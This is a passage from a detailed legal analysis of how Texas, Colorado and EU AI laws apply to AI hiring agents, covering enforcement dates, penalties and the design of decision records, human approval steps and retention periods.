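Test results are more ambiguous. If the company measures a gap between men and women in March and still uses the unchanged agent in December, the report proves that it knew about the gap, which is not the same as intending it. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*, a 1979 case about a hiring preference for veterans, the US Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but a Texas court could well apply the same distinction.

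Under the Texas act, avoiding tests usually does not make a company with no discriminatory intent any safer, because a report of an accidental gap does not prove a violation and may help to show good faith. But the act gives such a company little reason to test, since without intent it has no violation to discover and does not need the defence. The defence is most useful when someone inside the company acted on a discriminatory motive that the company did not share.

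### A hiring gap that nobody intended

Suppose the Houston agent marks down applicants for gaps in their work history. It rejects 76 of 100 women and 60 of 100 equally qualified men, because more of the women have taken time off to raise children. Nobody at the company or the vendor wanted this result.

After a valid complaint, the attorney general could ask what data the agent uses, how the company measures the agent's performance and who checks its decisions. The request for other documents could cover the scores, the results and each applicant's sex, if the company recorded it. With these records, the state could prove that the agent rejected women more often than men. Rerunning applications with the gaps removed could show why.

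The state could not prove a violation from those facts, because a disparate impact is not enough "by itself" to demonstrate intent. That wording allows the state to use the 16-point difference alongside other evidence, such as a message from a manager who wanted fewer mothers on the staff. No such message exists in this case, so the company should win.

A rejected woman may have a better claim under federal employment law, which can make an employer liable for disparate impact even if it did not intend to discriminate. The employer would then have to show that penalising career gaps was job-related and necessary for the business. The records that were not enough to prove a violation of HB 149 could be decisive evidence in that case, which gives the company a stronger reason to keep them than anything in the Texas act.

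New York City requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias before using them, an approach that Sidley Austin contrasts with the Texas law's focus on intent. Houston cannot adopt a similar rule for AI hiring tools because HB 149 overrides local regulation of AI.

### What sandbox participants report

Chapter 553 creates a regulatory sandbox that exempts companies from some licensing and other rules while they test AI systems for up to 36 months. The state cannot waive the act's own prohibitions. An applicant must describe the system and its intended use and provide a plan for mitigating harm. It must also submit a "benefit assessment" (called a risk assessment in the earlier HB 1709) that addresses effects on consumers, privacy and public safety.

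Participants then report every quarter to the Texas Department of Information Resources, which oversees state technology. Each report must include performance metrics, an update on how the system mitigates risks, and feedback from consumers and other affected people who use the system. None of this requires participants to record individual decisions.

This is the closest the act comes to assessment before use and regular monitoring for private companies, and it is voluntary. The warehouse company has little reason to join, because it does not need a special licence to rank job applicants with AI. According to Chambers, the department had not publicised a standard application portal as of May 2026.

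### Automated denials of health care

Another 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 815, goes further than the EU or Colorado in utilisation review, the process of deciding whether a patient's treatment is medically necessary. A reviewing organisation may not use an automated decision system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". The ban covers simple algorithms as well as AI, and the definition of an automated decision system includes software that only suggests or recommends a decision.

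The Cigna doctors who signed denials in batches would probably violate this rule if their decisions counted as utilisation review, because their signatures would not change the software's part in the result. It is less clear whether a doctor could read the whole file and then agree with the software's recommendation to deny treatment. The word "partly" suggests that even this is risky, so a cautious insurer would use software to approve treatment or collect documents, but never to recommend a denial. The law still allows automated systems for administrative support and fraud detection.

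SB 815 does not require event logs, but the state insurance commissioner may audit the use of automated systems at any time, even if no one has complained. An organisation with no record of what its doctors read would find an audit difficult. Denial notices must give the principal reasons, the clinical basis, the source and description of the screening criteria, and how to appeal, including through review by an independent organisation.

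*SB 815* (2025), by the insurers' association TAHP, argues that Texas already had these protections because existing law let only a licensed Texas doctor decide that care was not medically necessary. That is a fair description of who had to make the decision, but the new law also limits what the doctor may use to make it. An earlier version, Schwertner and Cook's *S.B. No. 815*, would have required insurers to disclose whether they had used AI in any part of the claims process, but the final law left out this safeguard for patients.

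### AI in Texas government

The closest Texas equivalent of the EU's high-risk category applies only to government. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* covers "heightened scrutiny" systems, which are specifically intended to make, or be a controlling factor in, decisions about a person's access to a government service. An output is a controlling factor if it could alter the outcome or if officials act on it without meaningful human consideration.

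The exemptions closely follow Article 6(3) of the EU Act, including those for narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work. But Texas left out the EU rule that a listed system which profiles people is always high-risk. An agency could therefore argue that software scoring benefit claimants only prepares for an official's assessment.

State rules must require agencies and local governments to assess and document security risks, performance metrics and transparency measures for systems that remain covered, both before deployment and after any material change. State agencies or their vendors must also assess the risk of unlawful harm to protected groups, but these assessments are confidential. The state's AI code of ethics must address human oversight and redress. The department's board adopted the code and minimum standards in February 2026, according to GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial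 Intelligence Governance Work*.

People affected get a notice with general information about the system and its data sources. They can complain through the attorney general's website and ask the Department of Information Resources for an explanation. The act does not specify what the explanation must contain, and it gives them no right to have a person reconsider the decision.

SB 1964 has no general exclusion for fraud detection. If a Texas agency stops a family's food assistance because of an AI fraud flag, the system may need both an assessment and a notice. Under Colorado's fraud exclusion, it might need neither. The Texas rules for heightened scrutiny systems would not apply if the City of Houston used the warehouse agent to choose its own staff, because a job is not a government service.

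## When the duties apply and how they are enforced

The Texas act has applied since 1 January 2026. Colorado's act covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, and the EU's duties for hiring, credit and benefits systems start on 2 December 2027. Each law also has dates for when it is enacted, when it enters into force, when its duties begin to apply and when an authority can start enforcing them. These dates can be years apart.

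| Law | Enacted | In force | Main duties apply | Enforcement can cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 13 June 2024 | 1 August 2024 | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Breaches from those dates |
| Colorado's 2024 act (SB 24-205) | 17 May 2024 | Never; planned for 1 February 2026, then 30 June 2026 | Never | Nothing |
| Colorado's present act (SB 26-189) | 14 May 2026 | 1 January 2027; some rulemaking powers from 14 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Violations more than 14 days after a pending court ruling |
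| Texas act (HB 149) | 22 June 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | Violations from 1 January 2026 |

### How the EU moved its dates

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the duties for Annex III systems would have started on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them by 16 months. It also gave an extra year, until 2 August 2028, to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices. The European Commission proposed the package in November 2025, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date it took effect, six days before the original deadline.

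The European Union postponed the duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. That is a good reason to delay conformity assessments, since a provider without a standard has to guess what an authority will accept. It is a weaker reason to delay the simpler duties, because an employer does not need a technical standard to keep its logs for six months or to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system.

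The Commission had proposed that the start of the duties depend on when standards became available, with the present dates as the latest possible start. The final law fixes those dates. If the logging standards are late again, the duties will apply without them unless legislators pass another postponement.

### What already applies in the EU

The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025, so employers already may not use software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Employers must also support their staff's understanding of AI, but the Omnibus removed the requirement for a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, so they no longer have to guarantee any particular level.

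*EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the main change on 2 August 2026 was that transparency rules began to apply. A chatbot that interviews applicants must now make clear that it is an AI system, unless that is obvious. This rule does not affect the warehouse agent, because it only reads applications.

It is less clear when the right to an explanation under Article 86 starts to apply. The right is in a different chapter, so the Omnibus did not postpone it, and it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on a high-risk system, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. An employer could therefore answer a request today by saying its agent is not yet legally high-risk. That is probably the better reading, although it leaves Article 86 with no practical effect for 16 months. The applicant can still use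 the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

### Systems already on the EU market

Under Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals to the Omnibus, this exemption depends on when the provider first sold that type and model, so one lawful sale before the new date also exempts identical copies sold later.

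For example, a vendor could first sell a hiring agent in November 2027 and sell the same version to a new customer in 2029. The exemption covers "operators", which include deployers as well as providers, so the new customer would owe none of the Act's high-risk duties, even though it bought the agent more than a year after those duties began.

The postponement gave vendors 16 more months to release systems that may stay outside the high-risk rules for years. The exemption is less useful for AI agents than for most software, because vendors often replace the underlying model, and a replacement that noticeably changes the scores could well count as a significant design change. An employer that relies on the exemption should ask its vendor for the date of the first sale and a list of later changes.

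Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply with the EU AI Act by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. A city council using the old agent would therefore have to meet the Act's requirements from that date, while a private company using the same version would not.

### Colorado's changing start date

Colorado's 2024 act was due to start on 1 February 2026. After attempts to amend it failed in 2025, legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026, according to DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*. Governor Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, before the 2024 act could take effect (Holland & Knight, 2026).

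The new act applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, whenever the AI produced its output. If the Denver agent scores an application on 20 December and a recruiter rejects the applicant on 5 January because of the score, the act covers the rejection. The employer should give notice before the recruiter uses the score and must send an explanation by 4 February.

The Colorado Attorney General had to write the detailed rules in a few months. The office took informal comments until 13 July and filed a first draft on 11 August. It promised a revised draft by 23 September, but that draft is dated 6 October. The public hearing followed on 26 October. If the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, as Staney's newsletter reports, companies had six weeks to prepare for them.

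Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups from technology, banking and other industries objected to this timetable at the hearing. Crenshaw asked that the rules not apply until at least 12 months after their final publication, or that there be a grace period or staged deadlines. The objection is fair for requirements that first appeared in the rules, such as naming individual data sources, but less convincing for the notice, the explanation and the human review, which have been in the statute since May.

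The attorney general's office instead offered enforcement discretion, promising in the cover letter to the October draft to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies came into compliance. Crenshaw objected that the letter does not define those words and is not binding, and asked the office to put the policy in the rules. The objection is stronger because Attorney General Phil Weiser's term ends in January 2027, and a successor can take a different view.

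### The xAI lawsuit

A federal court order gives companies firmer protection than the letter does. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Weiser on 9 April 2026 to block the 2024 act. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) lists xAI's grounds as free speech, due process, equal protection and constitutional limits on state interference with interstate commerce. xAI argued that the act's discrimination provisions would force developers to change their models' outputs to fit the state's views. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later.

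xAI and Weiser then agreed to put the case on hold, but reports differ on what they agreed. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes a promise not to enforce the act against xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the state would not enforce the law at all until the court ruled.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), dated 27 April, supports Bloomberg's account. It bars the attorney general from starting any enforcement, including an investigation, over violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order does not limit this protection to xAI, and it also covers any law enacted in the same legislative session "replacing or amending" the 2024 act.

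That wording appears to cover the present act, since the legislature passed the act during the session and the order was clearly written with a replacement bill in mind. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that Polis signed it just after the session ended, so a strict reader might object that the wording does not apply.

Colorado's act applies from 1 January 2027, but the attorney general cannot yet enforce it. This is why Zweifel-Keegan, in an article of 20 November, could still call January the real start of compliance.

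xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to request the injunction. Counting from 19 November, the deadline is 17 December, or later if adoption was not yet final on that date. The court has no deadline for its ruling, so the protection will very probably last into 2027.

The order delays enforcement and also permanently bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur before the cut-off. If the court rules on 1 March 2027, the bar covers violations that occur by 15 March. But a violation may occur later than the decision it concerns. An employer that rejects someone on 1 March has until 31 March to send the explanation. If it sends nothing, it first breaches that duty after the protection has ended.

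Companies would be unwise to ignore the act in the meantime. The court could change the order, and an employer that has knowingly sent no notices for months may find it hard to argue that the next missing notice was an oversight. Applicants can also still sue for discrimination.

xAI may find the new act harder to challenge. The provisions that it said would force developers to change their outputs are gone, and most of what remains concerns disclosure, records and review. xAI could argue that compulsory disclosures also violate free speech, but US courts generally give states more room to require factual statements from businesses. It may also have to show that the act affects it, since a company that supplies a general-purpose model is often not a developer under the new definition.

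### Penalties and the chance to correct violations

| | EU AI Act | Colorado | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for most high-risk duties | Generally $20,000 per violation | $12,000 per curable violation, $200,000 per incurable one, $40,000 per day for a continuing one |
| Period for correction | No general right | 60 days, until 2030 | 60 days, with no end date |
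| Who enforces | National authorities or the AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general; state agencies can also sanction licence holders |
| Can individuals sue under the law? | The Act creates no claim for damages | No | No |

The EU maximum depends on a company's size. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, it is €60 million, or 3% of turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps". Orrick defines these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The maximum fine for a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore fell from €15 million to €3 million.

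The list of duties that carry this maximum includes the deployer's duties in Article 26 but not the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Each country sets its own penalty for a bank or benefits agency that skips the assessment. The AI Office has wider powers and can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision.

Colorado's general consumer protection law counts a separate violation for each consumer. If the Denver employer sent no explanation to the 77 applicants whom its agent filtered out, the maximum penalty would be $1.54 million. Texas's maximum penalty per violation is lower than Colorado's if the company can cure the violation, and much higher if it cannot. But Texas must first prove a prohibited use, which for discrimination means proving intent.

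Both states generally give companies 60 days to correct a violation. Colorado's attorney general must send a notice of violation only if they consider a cure possible. For example, an employer can send a late explanation, but it cannot warn an applicant before using the agent once it has already used it. The attorney general can also skip the cure period for knowing or repeated violations. Crenshaw wanted the rules to limit "knowing" and "repeated" to systemic or uncorrected failures, because a large employer will almost inevitably make the same small mistake twice.

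The subsection containing Colorado's cure period expires on 1 January 2030. It also requires the attorney general to report each January, from 2028, on enforcement actions and cure periods. The legislature will therefore receive only two reports, in 2028 and 2029, unless it extends the requirement.

To avoid a lawsuit in Texas, a company must also change its policies to prevent the violation from recurring. The act's penalties have been available for 11 months, but Texas's most prominent recent AI case, against OpenAI, relies on the state's older deceptive trade practices law. Investigations can remain confidential, so the number of public cases is a poor measure of how often the attorney general uses the act.

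Neither state law lets a rejected applicant sue over a breach of its duties. This protects companies from mass litigation over minor errors in a notice, but it leaves enforcement to one office in each state. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the new act in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the work would require 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department has other consumer protection staff, but on that budget it is likely to investigate very few employers.

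Discrimination suits remain the more serious risk for many companies, and Colorado limits how far they can shift that risk to others by contract. A contract term is void if it makes one side pay for the other's discriminatory use of automated decision-making technology. For instance, an employer could not make its vendor pay damages for a recruiter's prejudice. Both can still buy insurance, and a vendor that met its documentation duties can protect itself by contract against uses it did not intend.

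### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The department's intervention in the xAI case was the first under that order, according to Squire Patton Boggs. An assistant attorney general said the Colorado act threatened national and economic security by promoting "ideological bias".

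The Trump administration continued to criticise Colorado's 2024 act after the state repealed it. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that a federal proposal in July mentioned the act's ban on algorithmic discrimination. That criticism largely does not apply to the current act, which contains no such ban.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration needs an act of Congress, a court ruling or a valid federal regulation to override one. None of these had displaced Colorado's act by late November, when Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as its starting date, so companies should plan to comply. The Texas act is a less obvious target because it rules out liability for disparate impact alone, but a broad federal ban on state AI laws could override both acts.

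### Evidence from New York City

New York City has enforced a comparable duty since July 2023. Its Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for race and sex bias each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city council passed the law in 2021, and it took effect in January 2023.

In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

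These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, because nobody outside a company knows whether it uses a covered tool. The city's rules cover a tool only if it plays a dominant part in the decision, and each employer judges this for itself. The 18 audit reports would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but 9% if 200 did. A missing report may mean that the employer is breaking the law or that the law does not apply to it, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

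Nearly all the published audits reported selection rates for disadvantaged groups of at least 80% of the rate for the most favoured group, a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results could also have published nothing, either because they stopped using the tool or because they decided that the law did not cover it.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

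The audit is better evidence of weak enforcement than of widespread violations, because the 17 cases the auditors found were only potential violations. It also shows that a small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. Applicants cannot complain about a tool they do not know exists, and those who do know may not reach anyone who can help. Neither study can separate the effects of weak enforcement from those of the law's narrow scope or its low fines, which start at $500.

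Colorado is likely to have some of the same problems. An employer that wrongly decides its agent has no material influence will send applicants neither a notice nor an explanation, so they will have nothing to prompt a complaint. The presumption in Colorado's rules gives employers less freedom to exclude themselves than they have in New York, and the maximum penalty is much higher. But the attorney general has no list of the employers that use covered tools.

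EU authorities will have a partial list of the hiring products on the market, because providers must register Annex III systems, including those they consider exempt. An authority can ask the listed vendors for customer lists and then check employers without waiting for a complaint. The register may omit systems that Article 111 exempts, which could include many of the hiring tools in use in the first years after 2027.

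## What a decision record for an AI agent should contain

When an applicant or an authority asks about a rejection, the employer has to work out what the agent did, who approved the result and what the applicant was told. The decision record should let someone new to the case follow it from the application to the last letter.

### The fields of the record

In this table, "required" means that a law expressly makes the employer keep or disclose the item. "Implied" means that without the item, the employer could not carry out a duty or prove that it had done so. The Texas act does not make a private employer record any of these items.

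| Field | What to record | Status for a hiring decision |
|---|---|---|
| Person affected | Identity, contact details, language, job and its location | Implied (Colorado § 6-1-1704(3); EU Art. 26(11)) |
| Decision and date | The result and when it became final | Description required (Colorado § 6-1-1704(3)(a)); date implied (§ 6-1-1703) |
| Agent and model version | Product, version, developer and the version of each model | Product details required on request (Colorado § 6-1-1704(3)(b)); model versions implied (EU Art. 12(2)) |
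| Instructions in force | Prompts, scoring rules and the employer's settings | Good practice |
| Data used and its sources | Each input and where it came from | Types, categories and sources required on request (Colorado § 6-1-1704(3)(b)); the data itself implied (§ 6-1-1705(1)(a)(I)) |
| Tool calls | Each search or action, its result and any error | Implied (EU Art. 12(2)) |
| Output | Score, ranking or recommendation, with the main factors | Implied (Colorado § 6-1-1704(3)(a); EU Art. 12(2)) |
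| Threshold | The cut-off in force that day | Implied (Colorado § 6-1-1704(3)(a)) |
| Role of the output | How much it counted, and what else did | Required (Colorado § 6-1-1704(3)(a)); on request (EU Art. 86) |
| Human reviewer | Who decided, with what authority, and what they opened | Implied (EU Art. 26(2)); required only for remote biometric identification (Art. 12(3)) |
| Override and reason | The old result, the new one and why they differ | Good practice |
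| Notices sent | Text, date and channel | Implied (Colorado § 6-1-1703; EU Art. 26(7) and 26(11)) |
| Later review | Request, evidence, reviewer, result and reasons | Implied (Colorado § 6-1-1705(1)(a)(II)) |
| Deletion date | When each part of the record expires | Implied in the EU (GDPR Art. 5) |

The two fields marked only as good practice are among the most useful. An employer can change every score by editing the agent's instructions, even if the product's version number stays the same. If someone adds "prefer recent experience" on 1 February, parents returning to work may score lower, and the history of the instructions is the quickest way to find out why. The override field shows whether recruiters ever depart from the score, and for which applicants.

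Colorado's rules affect how much detail some fields need. Under the August draft by the Colorado Department of Law, an employer that gave the agent's score the same weight as its interviewers' scores had to explain this to the rejected candidate, so the record needs the weights. The employer also had to send the explanation by two methods if it had two, such as email and post, and in the language it normally used with the person. The link in the explanation had to show the applicant the agent's name and version immediately, which would be impossible if the employer had to ask its vendor for the version number. The adopted rules may differ on these details.

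The same draft barred "incomprehensible internal codes" from the data that applicants could request. If the agent writes "CERT_NF_03" when it finds no certificate, the record should also state in plain English that no certificate was found. Linking each reason to the evidence behind it helps too. Contestability argued in its comment on the rules that people must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with them.

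The record needs only the result and date of an identity check, not the identity document. Under the August draft, an employer that asked for a passport to confirm an applicant's identity had to delete it as soon as practical. Material that is the same for every applicant, such as the developer's documentation and the agent's test results, can go into one file for the whole system, which each decision record can reference. The law that the Colorado General Assembly passed lets developers announce updates in public release notes if they tell deployers directly. The employer should save a copy of those notes, since the developer may later edit the web page.

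### What changes when an agent does the work

Unlike a simple scoring formula, which calculates a number from a fixed set of facts, an agent may take 40 steps to reach a score, choosing some of them as it goes. A mistake at any step can determine the result, so each log entry needs a step number and a reference to the step that led to it. Without these, an investigator can see that a search failed but not whether the score depended on it.

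An agent may also use several models, perhaps one to read the CV and another to write the score. Vendors often request a model by a general name, which its supplier can later assign to a newer version, so the log should include the exact version that the supplier's system reports for each call. Colorado's August draft would have helped by requiring a company that built its product on another firm's language model to obtain that firm's documentation, as far as possible, and pass it on.

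The log should keep the data the agent retrieved and the time it retrieved them, because the source may change by the next day. For example, a link to a certificate register proves little if the register added the certificate after the agent checked. The employer also cannot recover a lost score by running the agent again, because a language model can produce different outputs from the same input.

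If an agent keeps a memory and handles 87 applications in a single session, the tenth CV may affect how it scores the eleventh. The simplest remedy is to start a new session for each applicant and record that the agent did so.

Finally, an agent can act on its own output. An agent with access to email can score an applicant and send a rejection within a second, whereas a score stored in a database has no effect until someone uses it. The log needs separate entries for the instruction to send the message and the mail server's response, because the instruction alone does not prove that the message was sent.

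### Which step is the decision

Suppose the agent gives an application 61 points, compares this with a cut-off of 70, marks the applicant as rejected and sends an email. Colorado defines a consequential decision as covering any "decision, determination, or action" about a person, which is wide enough to include an agent's own acts. But the definition excludes the routine "communication of decisions" if the message does not itself materially influence the result, and this email only reports a decision already made.

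A workable rule is that the decision happens at the step after which the applicant is no longer considered unless someone reinstates them. That step is the change of status to "rejected" if the agent works alone, or the recruiter's approval if one is required. Under Colorado's law, the approval is still the decision even if the recruiter approves everything. But in Dublin, the employer should also treat the score as a possible automated decision under the GDPR because of the *SCHUFA* judgment.

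The choice affects deadlines. If the status changes on 15 March 2028 and the emails go out on 20 March, the 30 days for Colorado's explanation end on 14 April. An employer that counted from the email would think it had until 19 April.

An agent that picks ten people from 87 may never mark the other 77 as rejected, which leaves the employer with no rejection date to count from. The agent should write an entry for each of the 77 when the shortlist closes.

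### Where to pause for approval

Before rejecting an applicant, the agent should pause for human review after it has gathered its evidence and proposed a result, but before it changes the applicant's status. Pausing just before the rejection email is too late, because a recruiter who already sees "rejected" on the screen is reversing a decision instead of making one. Irreversible steps need their own pause earlier in the process.

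The approval should apply to one exact proposal, and any change to the evidence, the score or the message should cancel it. Suppose a recruiter approves a rejection at 14:10, and at 14:15 the agent repeats a search and finds the missing certificate. If the approval still stands, the agent can send a rejection that the recruiter approved without seeing the certificate.

The software that sends the emails has to enforce the approval requirement. An instruction in the agent's prompt to wait for approval is weaker, because the agent may misread it or lose track of it during a long task. The email tool can block any rejection email that lacks a valid approval number for that proposal.

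### The states of a decision

A decision can pass through five states, and the record gains an entry at each.

| State | What has happened | What to write |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has a result, but it has no effect yet | Output, evidence, failed searches and the planned action |
| Approved | A person with authority has accepted the proposal | Who, when, what they opened and their own reasons |
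| Changed | A person has replaced the result before it took effect | Old and new results, who changed it and why |
| Carried out | The software has completed the action | Time, recipient and whether delivery succeeded |
| Reversed | A person has undone the result after it took effect | Who, why, the new evidence and what nobody could undo |

Few decisions pass through all five stages. If a recruiter changes a proposed rejection to an interview, for example, the decision goes from proposed to changed to carried out. The system should add each new entry without replacing earlier ones. If it overwrites "rejected" with "interview", nobody can later find the cases where the agent was wrong.

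When a recruiter approves 22 rejections with one click, the employer has still made 22 decisions. Each decision needs its own entry, with the batch size and the time the recruiter spent on the batch.

A software failure can also leave an action between two states. If the system crashes after the approval, the agent may have no record of whether the email was sent and may send it again. Giving every planned action a unique number lets the email tool detect the repeat. If a message bounces, the state should stay at "approved" until someone has tried another address.

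### Testing a published trace format against the table

Developers already use traces, which are lists of linked, timed steps, to record what agents do. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software monitoring, has published conventions for tracing generative AI. In 2025, these covered model calls, tool calls and whole agent runs. Each step has a start time, an end time and a reference to the step above it, a structure that suits an agent's branching work.

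| Fields in the decision record | Coverage in OpenTelemetry's 2025 conventions |
|---|---|
| Agent and model version; tool calls | Standard fields for the names of agents, models and tools, and for errors |
| Instructions; data used; output; arguments and results of tool calls | Standard fields, but off unless the developer turns them on |
| Person affected; decision and date; threshold; role of the output; human reviewer; override; notices; later review; deletion date | No standard fields for these |

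The conventions therefore cover five of the 14 fields, wholly or partly. That suits a format meant to help engineers find slow or broken steps. Leaving out content by default is also sensible, since prompts often contain personal data. But a hiring company that kept the default could prove that its agent called a model at 09:15 and still not know what score the model returned.

A trace is a poor place to store the threshold and the reviewer, although developers can add custom fields for them. Companies often keep only a sample of their traces and delete them after a few weeks, while a decision record has to exist for every applicant and last for years. It is better to put the trace's ID in the decision record, turn on content capture for the steps that matter, and copy those steps before the trace expires.

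The user-override event in the draft ISO/IEC 24970 standard would fill one of the gaps. But people usually send letters to applicants, or review a decision three weeks later, outside the system that writes the log.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company uses one agent to hire shift planners in Denver, Dublin and Dallas. The vendor first sold the agent in January 2028, so the EU's exemption for older systems does not apply. The agent awards up to 50 points for experience, 30 for two certificates and 20 for knowledge of planning software. The company interviews applicants who score at least 70.

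An applicant who lives in Denver applies for all three posts on one form. On 15 March 2028 the agent gives the application 61 points and a recruiter approves the rejection. This is the record as it stands in April.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person affected | Applicant 20417; email and postal address on file; English; shift planner in Denver, Dublin and Dallas |
| Decision and date | No interview for any of the three posts; 15 March 2028, 15:40 in Denver |
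| Agent and model version | Hiring agent 6.1, with the vendor's name; reading model 3.4; scoring model 5.0 |
| Instructions in force | Scoring rules, version 12, since 1 February 2028; no local changes |
| Data used and its sources | Form and CV, from the applicant; first-aid certificate, from the first-aid register; safety certificate, from the applicant's CV only |
| Tool calls | 09:12, first-aid register: valid. 09:13 and 09:14, safety register: no answer |
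| Output | 61 out of 100: experience 31, certificates 15, software 15 |
| Threshold | 70 for all three posts |
| Role of the output | Decisive; the recruiter considered nothing else |
| Human reviewer | Recruiter 14; trained, with authority to override; approved 22 rejections in three minutes; did not open this application |
| Override and reason | None on 15 March |
| Notices sent | AI notice on the application form; rejection by email, 15 March; Colorado explanation by email and post, 17 March |
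| Later review | Request on 22 March, with a copy of the safety certificate; receipt confirmed on 23 March; reviewer 3 found the certificate valid and reversed the rejection on 5 April; Denver and Dublin reopened, Dallas post already filled |
| Deletion date | Separate dates for logs and record, by post |

The tool calls show the agent's mistake. Its search of the safety register got no response, but it gave no points for the certificate, as if the search had worked and found none. With the missing 15 points, the applicant would have scored 76. A record that contained only "certificate not found" would not have shown whether the search had failed or the register had no certificate. The company could have prevented the error by blocking any proposed rejection that depended on a failed search.

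The company had until 14 April to send Colorado's explanation. Using the record, it could write:

> On 15 March 2028 we decided not to interview you for the job of shift planner in Denver. An automated system scored your application 61 out of 100, and we interview people who score at least 70. A recruiter approved the result without opening your application. The main reason for the score was that the system could not confirm your safety certificate, because the register did not respond. This link lists the system's name, version, developer and data sources. You can also use it to request your personal data, correct mistakes or ask a trained person to review the decision.

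Most employers would be reluctant to send the third sentence. But a vaguer one, such as "a recruiter considered your application", would be false, and the company's own record would prove it.

The record also shows that the company could not rebut Colorado's presumption that the score influenced the decision. The recruiter spent about eight seconds on each case, and Staney reports that, under the adopted rules, it matters whether the decision-maker had time for an independent review. It would help the company little to claim the ground for rebuttal that Crenshaw mentions, a consistently applied hard cut-off, because the company applied its cut-off to the agent's own score.

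The Dublin applicant could ask for an explanation under Article 86 of the EU Act, and the same fields of the record would provide it. The Act gave the applicant no right to the review that reopened the post. The company reopened it because the same failed search had caused both rejections.

In Texas, most of what the attorney general could demand after a complaint concerns the system as a whole, so the system file would cover it. The applicant's record could fall under the request for other documents reasonably necessary to the investigation. These requests go to the person named in the complaint, so if the complaint names only the employer and the vendor holds the logs, the employer needs a contract that lets it obtain them.

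### How long to keep each part

The three posts have different dates, even though they share one score.

| | Denver | Dublin | Dallas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the decision | By 14 April 2028 | On request | None under the Texas act |
| Agent's logs | No separate period | At least until 15 September 2028 | None under the Texas act |
| Records showing compliance | At least until 15 March 2031 | No fixed period for individual decisions | None under the Texas act |
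| Other employment law | Hiring records until 15 March 2033 | Discrimination claims normally within six months, at most 12 | Hiring records until 15 March 2029 |

The last row lengthens the retention period for Denver, because Colorado's three-year minimum applies only if no other law requires a longer period. Colorado's Protecting Opportunities and Workers' Rights Act of 2023 requires employers to keep application forms and other hiring records for five years. A lender in Denver could delete a comparable record in 2031 if no other law applied, but an employer has to wait until 2033. For the Dallas post, a federal rule requires employers with at least 15 staff to keep hiring records for a year.

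In Dublin, the minimum retention period for the logs ends at about the same time as the normal deadline for a discrimination claim. The Irish authority that hears these claims can extend the deadline to 12 months for good reason, so deleting the logs in September 2028 would be risky. Keeping them until shortly after 15 March 2029 would cover the extension, and the employer could explain that choice under the GDPR.

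Later events start new retention periods. The review on 5 April produced new logs, which the company should keep until at least 5 October 2028. The reversal is arguably a new consequential decision under Colorado law, which would start a three-year period ending on 5 April 2031. If the company calculates every date from the first rejection, it could delete the proof of its review too early. The company should also suspend deletion as soon as it learns of a claim or an investigation.

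Time zones can also shift a date. An approval at 18:30 on 15 March in Denver falls at 00:30 on 16 March in Dublin. Logs should use one standard time for every event, and the record can add the local time.

### What the storage costs

If an agent logs 40 events per decision and each event takes 2 kilobytes (kB), each decision needs 80 kB of storage. A company that makes 10,000 decisions a year would then produce 800 megabytes of logs a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Keeping all the logs for five years would take 4 gigabytes.

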